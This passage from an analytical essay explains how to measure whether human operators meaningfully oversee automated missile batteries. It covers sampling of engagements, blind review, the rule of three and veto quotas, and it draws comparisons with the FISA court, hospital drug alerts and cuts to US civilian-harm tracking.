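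Unlike a driver on a motorway, a battery's crew faces an enemy who can study its habits. An enemy who learns what the battery mistakes for a missile can cause more of those mistakes by sending decoys or broadcasting false identities, and can wait until the crew is tired. All the calculations from past records assume that future announcements will resemble past ones, but an enemy can behave predictably for a year and then change its behavior overnight.

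### Restarting the record after a change

Software updates can also suddenly change the base rate of errors. The Volvo study had this problem with its two updates. The dealership's paperwork gave little detail about the changes, and a researcher learned only from a test drive that the automatic steering now stayed on in places where it used to cut out. Reagan and colleagues analysed the groups separately, although this left ten or fewer drivers in each. They still couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the software, because they had also changed whom they recruited and how they trained the drivers.

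Suppose a battery makes 10,000 announcements in a year with an error rate of 0.2%, so 20 are wrong. An update then raises the error rate to 2%, and the next 800 announcements, about a month's worth, include 16 errors. Pooling all the announcements gives 36 errors in 10,800, or 0.33%, a sixth of the current rate. At the same pace, the pooled rate would take nearly ten months after the update to reach 1%. An operator who relies on her whole experience of the machine will be slow to notice the change for the same reason.

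The battery should therefore start a new veto record after the update and estimate *e* and *h* afresh. The same applies when commanders widen the classes of target the system may attack, move it near an air route, replace much of the crew, or learn that the enemy has changed tactics. A new record also protects operators from unfair suspicion. If the update made the system ten times more accurate, even a careful crew would suddenly veto less often, and comparing its veto rate with last year's average would make it look negligent.

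A new record started after each update is short at first. If reviewers find no errors in the first 500 announcements after an update, the error base rate could still be as high as 0.6%. A trainer can repeat her planted errors in a simulator as soon as the new software arrives, which gives an early estimate of the catch rate but doesn't show how often the new version errs in the field. The old record is still useful as a source of errors to plant. But an army that updates its weapons every month may never have a long record for any version, and the performance of earlier versions would give it little basis for trusting the current one.

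## Reviewing engagements afterwards, and what to report beside the veto count

A commander can use a new record to identify which engagements to count, but reviewers still have to judge which of them were wrong. They don't have time to judge 10,000, but a few hundred can be enough to estimate both the error base rate and the catch rate, if the reviewers pick them at random and include engagements that the operators let pass.

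### Drawing the sample

Suppose a battery made 10,000 announcements last year and its operators vetoed 20. A random sample of 500 announcements would contain about one veto, which is too few to learn much from. Reviewers would learn more by examining all 20 vetoes and a random 500 of the 9,980 passes.

Suppose the reviewers decide that 15 of the vetoes were right and that 10 of the 500 passes were wrong. If 2% of the sampled passes were wrong, then about 200 of all the passes were, and the reviewers can fill in the whole table:

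| | Vetoed | Passed (estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagement | 15 | 200 | 215 |
| Correct engagement | 5 | 9,780 | 9,785 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The estimated error base rate is 2.15%, and the estimated catch rate is 15/215, or 7%. (The ceiling *v*/*e* alone would only have shown that the catch rate was at most about 9%.) These estimates extrapolate from only ten errors, so the true number of wrong passes could be anywhere from about 96 to 364, and the catch rate anywhere from 4% to 14%. Even 14% would be alarming, and establishing this took only 520 reviews.

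A computer should draw the passes from a complete list. If the battery's commander chooses them, or reviewers pick the engagements with the best recordings, the sample will probably contain too many easy cases.

Reviewers can sample dangerous cases more heavily without biasing the estimated error rate, as long as they weight each group by its size. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends higher sampling rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Suppose 1,000 passes were near a civil air route and 9,000 were elsewhere. Reviewers check 300 from each group and find 15 errors near the route and 3 elsewhere. Pooling the samples gives 18 errors in 600, or 3%. This is too high because half the sample comes from near the route, where only a tenth of the passes occurred. Applying the 5% error rate to the 1,000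 passes near the route and the 1% rate to the other 9,000 gives an estimated 140 errors in 10,000, or 1.4%.

The EDPS paper also warns that sampling finds errors only after the harm has occurred, and that people whose cases are not in the sample may get no redress. A command should therefore also investigate every credible report of a wrong attack, but leave those cases out of the estimate unless the computer drew them for the sample.

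### Keeping the reviewers blind

A reviewer who knows that an operator let an attack proceed may assume the attack was probably fine. The files given to reviewers should therefore mix vetoed and unvetoed engagements and leave out what the operator did. Lijo recommends the same precaution for measuring errors in AI-assisted office work, where auditors check the finished product without knowing whether the worker had help from an AI.

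Blinding reviewers is harder with weapons, because wreckage shows that an attack went ahead. The command could split the job between two reviewers. One gets the recording up to the end of the countdown and judges whether an attack was justified on that evidence. The other finds out what the target was, without ever seeing the operator's screen.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when wrong engagements are rare, these mistakes can greatly inflate the count. Suppose 2 of 1,000 passes were wrong. A reviewer who correctly identifies 90% of wrong engagements, but also marks 1% of correct ones as wrong, will mark about 12 as wrong, six times the true number. If a second reviewer of the same quality must independently agree, the expected number falls to about 1.7. Two reviewers who work together and share a theory about the transponder fault won't achieve this, because they will tend to mark the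 same correct engagements as wrong.

### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers may find no errors at all. If a share *q* of the passes are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen passes are all correct is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

*n* · ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which also gave the earlier limit on an operator who never vetoes. A sample of 300 with no wrong passes shows with 95% confidence that the share of wrong passes is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes a sample of 3,000 with none.

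A limit of 1% still allows for about 100 wrong attacks in a battery with 9,980 passes. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Lijo uses the rule to ask when a person could reasonably stop checking an AI's drafts. In his example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below 0.85%, and it takes 352 audited drafts without an error to establish that. A crew that wants to spend less time on a class of track likewise first has to check that class thoroughly.

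The rule holds only if reviewers would have recognised any error. If they would recognise only half, the upper limit on the error rate doubles, and 300 reviews that find no errors put the rate below 2%. Errors must also be independent, and those within a single raid may not be, so 300 engagements from 15 raids may count as far fewer. A battery with only 12 engagements in a year should review them all. If all 12 were correct, the battery made no errors that year, but the result is still compatible with a long-run error rate of about 22%.

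### Reviewing only vetoes and disasters

Militaries have good reasons to examine an attack that killed the wrong people, and an operator's veto may also prompt questions, but an ordinary pass does not. Suppose the battery in the table reviewed only its 20 vetoes and the 3 of its 200 wrong attacks that came to public notice. Its records would contain 18 known errors, of which operators had caught 15. The catch rate would appear to be 83% when it was really 7%.

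In general, if a share *r* of the wrong attacks comes to light, the apparent catch rate is

*h* / (*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))

When *r* is 1, every wrong attack is discovered and the formula gives the true catch rate. As *r* falls, the apparent catch rate rises towards 100%, so a military that becomes worse at discovering its mistakes will seem to have better operators. If only one of the 200 wrong attacks had been discovered, the same crew would appear to have caught 94% of the errors.

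Reviewing the vetoes alone would show only whether operators object too readily. Here, 75% of the vetoes were right.

### Finding out what the target was

After a veto, reviewers can often easily establish what the target was because it still exists. If it was an airliner, for example, it lands and air traffic control can identify it. After a successful attack, reviewers may have only scraps of metal on the seabed, or a collapsed building in territory they can't enter. So they will tend to have the worst evidence about passes, the group they most need to judge.

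Reviewers should record "cannot tell" as a separate answer. Suppose they review 300 passes and find 234 correct, 6 wrong and 60 impossible to determine. The error rate in the sample is between 2% (if all 60 were correct) and 22% (if all 60 were wrong). Dropping the 60 gives 2.5%, but this assumes that the undetermined cases resemble the others. They may well differ, since a strange object that left little trace is more likely to have been something other than a missile.

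Reviewers can also repeat the machine's mistake if they rely on the same data. A reviewer who looked up the Minab school in the targeting database after the strike would have found it listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility and marked the attack as correct. Better evidence comes from a source that the weapon did not use, such as a neighbouring radar, flight records, fresh satellite images or people on the ground. Ghanem's ratio for checks that fail together applies to reviewers as much as to operators. If 4 of 6 errors came from a shared database, reviewers who relied on it would find only the other 2.

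The command must also keep enough data to reconstruct the decision, including the raw radar returns, the software version and a recording of the screen. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers at the September hearing on military AI, covered by Military Times, to ask whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He warned that it can be hard to tell how a more complex system produced a particular recommendation.

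### The weakening of US civilian-harm tracking

In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by the planned finish in September 2025. The department had made real progress until February 2025, when senior officials proposed drastic cuts. As of April 2026, the Secretary had announced no decision on the proposals, but much of the department had acted as if he had approved them.

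For anyone who wants to estimate *e*, the most serious loss was an Army database for storing civilian-harm reports in a standard form. The Army had finished three of five planned test versions and was on course to begin using the database on 1 October 2025, but then stopped the funding. The steering committee in charge of the plan had not met since December 2024, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the department's hub for this work, had lost its leaders and many of its staff. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the center and to have a policy on civilian casualties.

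The inspector general also criticised how the department had measured its progress. The department's organisations reported their own progress through an online tool, and an official in the Pentagon's policy office said the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, replied that it had verified the commands' reports against documents, but the inspectors could not get access to the tool to confirm this. An army that lets crews report their own errors could have the same problem.

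The Pentagon disputed some of the findings. The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law, so the inspector general listed that recommendation as unresolved.

According to The Intercept (2026), the US commander of the Iran war said on the day the report came out that his forces could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped, though people would still have had to examine the images and talk to witnesses. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Such an assistant could repeat the original targeting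 mistakes faster if it drew on the same data.

In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash over civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

Even a well-staffed office has to decide which attacks to include. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's figure for 2025 excludes everyone killed in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. An error rate calculated from the same records would also leave out those strikes.

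### A court that refuses almost nothing

Other institutions have had to defend very low refusal rates. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on US government requests for surveillance in intelligence cases. Critics called it a rubber stamp, and Lawfare noted in 2013 that it approved over 99% of requests.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court told Congress in a letter that 24.4% of the matters submitted to it between July and September 2013 had involved substantive changes after it made inquiries or took other action. Its approval figures also left out applications that the government altered or withheld before final submission, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. Suppose the 24.4% figure and the court's approval rate of more than 99% applied to the same 1,000 applications. The court would have refused fewer than 10, and 244 would have changed after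 it acted, so counting only refusals would miss at least 96% of its objections.

The court's figure is good evidence that somebody was reading the applications. It excludes corrected typing errors, but a change can be as modest as an additional fact, so 24.4% is not an error rate. It also can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because it doesn't include the bad applications the court approved. KBIA (2013) was more critical, citing the same letter's disclosure that the court's staff may meet government lawyers two or three times a week. This could make the court look like a partner in preparing the applications it is supposed to judge. An outside reviewer would need to read a sample of approved applications to find out which description fits better.

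Since 2015, the law has required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish how many applications the court granted, modified or denied. A targeting staff could easily report the same three counts to its own inspectors, along with the number of proposals withdrawn after an informal warning. The count of modified proposals is less useful for a missile crew, because nobody can negotiate changes to an interceptor launch in ten seconds. But the crew could still report engagements it delayed or handed to another battery.

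### Hospital alerts

In hospitals, the roles are reversed, and software checks the doctor's decisions. Prescribing software shows an alert when, for instance, a patient may be allergic to a drug, but the doctor can override it. Doctors often do, which might mean that they ignore good warnings or that the software produces too many bad ones. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by reviewing patients' records and judging whether each override was justified.

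Suppose the software at each of two hospitals issues 1,000 alerts, and the doctors override 900 of them. Reviewers read the records and agree with 95% of the overrides at one hospital and 60% at the other. The first hospital has 45 unjustified overrides and the second has 360, although both override 90% of alerts. The first hospital should probably fix its software, while the second should find out why its doctors dismiss sound warnings.

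The method works because the record often contains facts that the alert did not use, such as that the patient has taken the drug safely for years. Reviewers of weapon engagements would need equally good records. They would also be tempted, like reviewers of drug alerts, to judge by results, since a reckless attack looks fine if the target turns out to be a missile, as does an unwise override if the patient comes to no harm.

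Reviewers who look only at overrides will miss doctors who obeyed a bad alert and withheld a drug the patient needed. Operators of a battery similarly obey the machine when they let an attack go ahead.

### When the veto count becomes a target

Suppose a commander who worries about rubber-stamping tells the battery in the table to veto at least 1% of announcements. Its operators now need 100 vetoes instead of 20. If they choose the other 80 at random from the 9,980 passes, they will stop one or two more wrong attacks and about 78 correct ones. The veto rate rises fivefold, but the catch rate only rises from 7% to less than 8%. Operators may instead meet the quota the easiest way, by vetoing attacks on drones that were going to crash into the sea anyway. Those vetoes would harm nobody, but they wouldn't stop any wrong attacks.

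Penalties for lost targets have the opposite effect. The ideal operator described earlier, with a *d′* of 3 and an error base rate of 0.5%, catches 90% of the errors if she treats a wrong attack as 100 times as bad as a lost target. If her superiors punish lost targets so severely that she treats the two as equally bad, she catches 40%. Of 50 wrong attacks in 10,000 announcements, she then lets through 30 instead of 5, although her eyesight, training and equipment have not changed.

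The EDPS paper describes pressure of this kind in civilian offices. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they received. Staff could override the software, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to people on welfare, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many processed them without a proper review. In an EU study of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implied.

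If every veto requires a form and an interview, operators are more likely to object by switching the battery to standby, which nobody counts as an objection. Suppose vetoes fall from 20 a year to 5 while switches to standby rise from 10 to 60. A commander who saw only the veto count might wrongly conclude that the crew had become more trusting. The commander should see both counts, as well as changes of mode and requests to another unit to hold fire.

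Reducing harm is a better target than meeting a veto quota. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In the paper's most demanding version, oversight must also limit the risks that human intervention creates. The operators in the table prevented 15 wrong attacks, lost 5 valid targets and let through about 200 errors. A commander who has this information, which no quota could have produced, has little need for a quota.

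### Time, evidence, second opinions and reasons

Reviews take months, and a commander will want earlier signs of trouble. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human review, with measurements that should show whether an organisation meets them.

| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task unaided | Catch rate on seeded errors without the machine's help |
| There is enough time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
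| The evidence is there when she decides | Missing items in decision records |
| She judges before seeing the machine's answer | Share of decisions with a prior judgement; how often it differs from the machine's |
| She stays vigilant | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate compared with the machine's error rate |
| She is independent of the machine's builders | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
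| She can stop the machine | Time needed to halt it in exercises |

The list comes from an analysis of software security, and Ghanem has not tested whether organisations that score well on it catch more errors. Several of the measurements can mislead, but they are still more useful than a veto count because most of them identify a specific problem a commander could fix.

Review time is most informative when it is very short. If opening a track's history takes three seconds, an operator who decides in one second has not opened it. Longer times are ambiguous, since the operator may have been checking the track, confused or distracted. An operator who allows an attack to proceed presses nothing, so the log may contain no decision time.

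Checking less can lead to more missed errors. Lijo gave an AI reviewer short financial briefs, each with nine figures to check. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. These numbers may not carry over to a human crew. Checking less can be sensible when errors are rare, so a commander who sees review times fall should find out whether the machine improved before she blames the crew.

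A log of which displays an operator opened has a similar weakness, because opening a transponder record is not the same as reading it. Operators who know that inspectors count clicks will open displays whether or not they read them. Comparing how often an operator opens them for different groups of tracks is more revealing. An operator who opens the history for 60% of tracks near the air route and 5% of those over the sea is probably directing her attention sensibly. One who opens it for 30% of both may be doing so out of habit.

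A judgement recorded before the machine gives its answer is better evidence, because the operator can't have copied it. An audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS paper treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. If officers had first recorded their own assessments, and these had matched the software's in 80% of cases, auditors would know that officers often changed their minds when the software disagreed. The auditors would still have to find out whether those changes were improvements.

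In a missile battery, the announcement reveals the machine's answer, and ten seconds is too little time to withhold it until the operator has made a judgement. The EDPS paper suggests that operators judge before seeing the machine's answer when a task is not urgent, and the practice on unlabelled recordings described earlier would have them do so. Agreement between operator and machine on those recordings also needs careful interpretation, because if 99% of them show real threats, an operator who labels everything a threat without looking will agree with an accurate machine about 99% of the time.

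Disagreement between two reviewers has the same problem. Suppose 200 of 10,000 engagements are wrong, and two reviewers each independently flag 70% of the errors and never flag a correct engagement. Both will flag 98 errors, only one will flag another 84, and both will miss 18. They disagree about 84 engagements in 10,000, so their agreement rate is 99.2%. Two reviewers who approved every engagement without opening a file would agree 100% of the time. That difference is easy to overlook in a summary, so it is better to report how many engagements each reviewer flagged and how many both flagged.

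The EDPS paper distinguishes between a second person checking the first one's decision and two people judging separately at the same time. The reviewers above together miss 9% of the errors because they work separately. If the second sees the first's verdict and adopts it in 80% of cases, they miss about 26%. A second reviewer may therefore add much less by checking the first one's decision than by judging separately.

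Reasons are useful when someone can check them. "No transponder reply and no matching flight plan" refers to two records that a reviewer can look up, while "assessed as hostile" could be written in every file. Asking for reasons only after a veto discourages vetoes, because it makes objecting more work than staying silent. A commander could instead ask operators, at the end of a shift, to explain a few randomly chosen decisions, including both vetoes and engagements they allowed. Their answers may be sincere but still made up after the fact, since people can give a sensible reason for something they did out of habit.

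Words for certainty also need fixed meanings. Under the Pentagon's 2022 plan, the Joint Staff had to standardise the terms that operators and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. The DoD Office of Inspector General judged that the work might not achieve the plan's aim, and the Joint Staff disagreed. If one analyst's "probable" means 60% and another's means 90%, a reviewer can't tell from the written reasons which of them had good grounds to attack.

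### What official guidance asks for

The EDPS paper recommends that outsiders regularly audit how far operators depend on the machine, whether they see its answer too early, whether the display helps them intervene, and whether their training and workplace encourage them to challenge it. It also suggests occasional simulated anomalies, which are similar to seeded errors, and describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their human overseers. An armed force is unlikely to publish its catch rate, but it could give the figure to a parliamentary committee in secret.

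The paper gives advice about automated decisions in general, and it says it does not try to interpret the law. It is useful for weapons because of the questions it tells auditors to ask.

Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight among several layers. In a battery, the operator would deal with single engagements, engineers would look for patterns across hundreds of them, and inspectors would enforce the rules. The operator can't see that the software has begun to misread one type of transponder across fifty batteries, so it would be unfair to expect her vetoes to reveal it.

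Ghanem would require random-sample audits for machines that act unless a person stops them. Ghanem predicts that when there are many decisions, these audits will catch more errors than asking people to approve each action, but reports no test of this. Ghanem also reserves the act-unless-stopped arrangement mainly for actions that can be undone, and a missile launch cannot be.

A weapon can comply with the Pentagon's directive on autonomy without anyone measuring how well its crews exercise their judgement. The inspector general's May report addresses the crews more directly, recommending that commands receive sample rules for identifying targets, procedures for the teams that direct strikes, and training against cognitive bias. These might raise a catch rate, but someone would have to measure the rate before and after the changes to know whether they did.

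The US procedures for reviewing attacks deal mainly with harm to civilians. Central Command's 2018 policy, for example, set up a process for tracking and investigating allegations and incidents of civilian casualties. Starting there is right if the aim is to answer to the victims. But an attack that nobody complains about may never enter such a process, and if a battery destroyed a friendly drone over open sea, there would be no civilian casualties to report.
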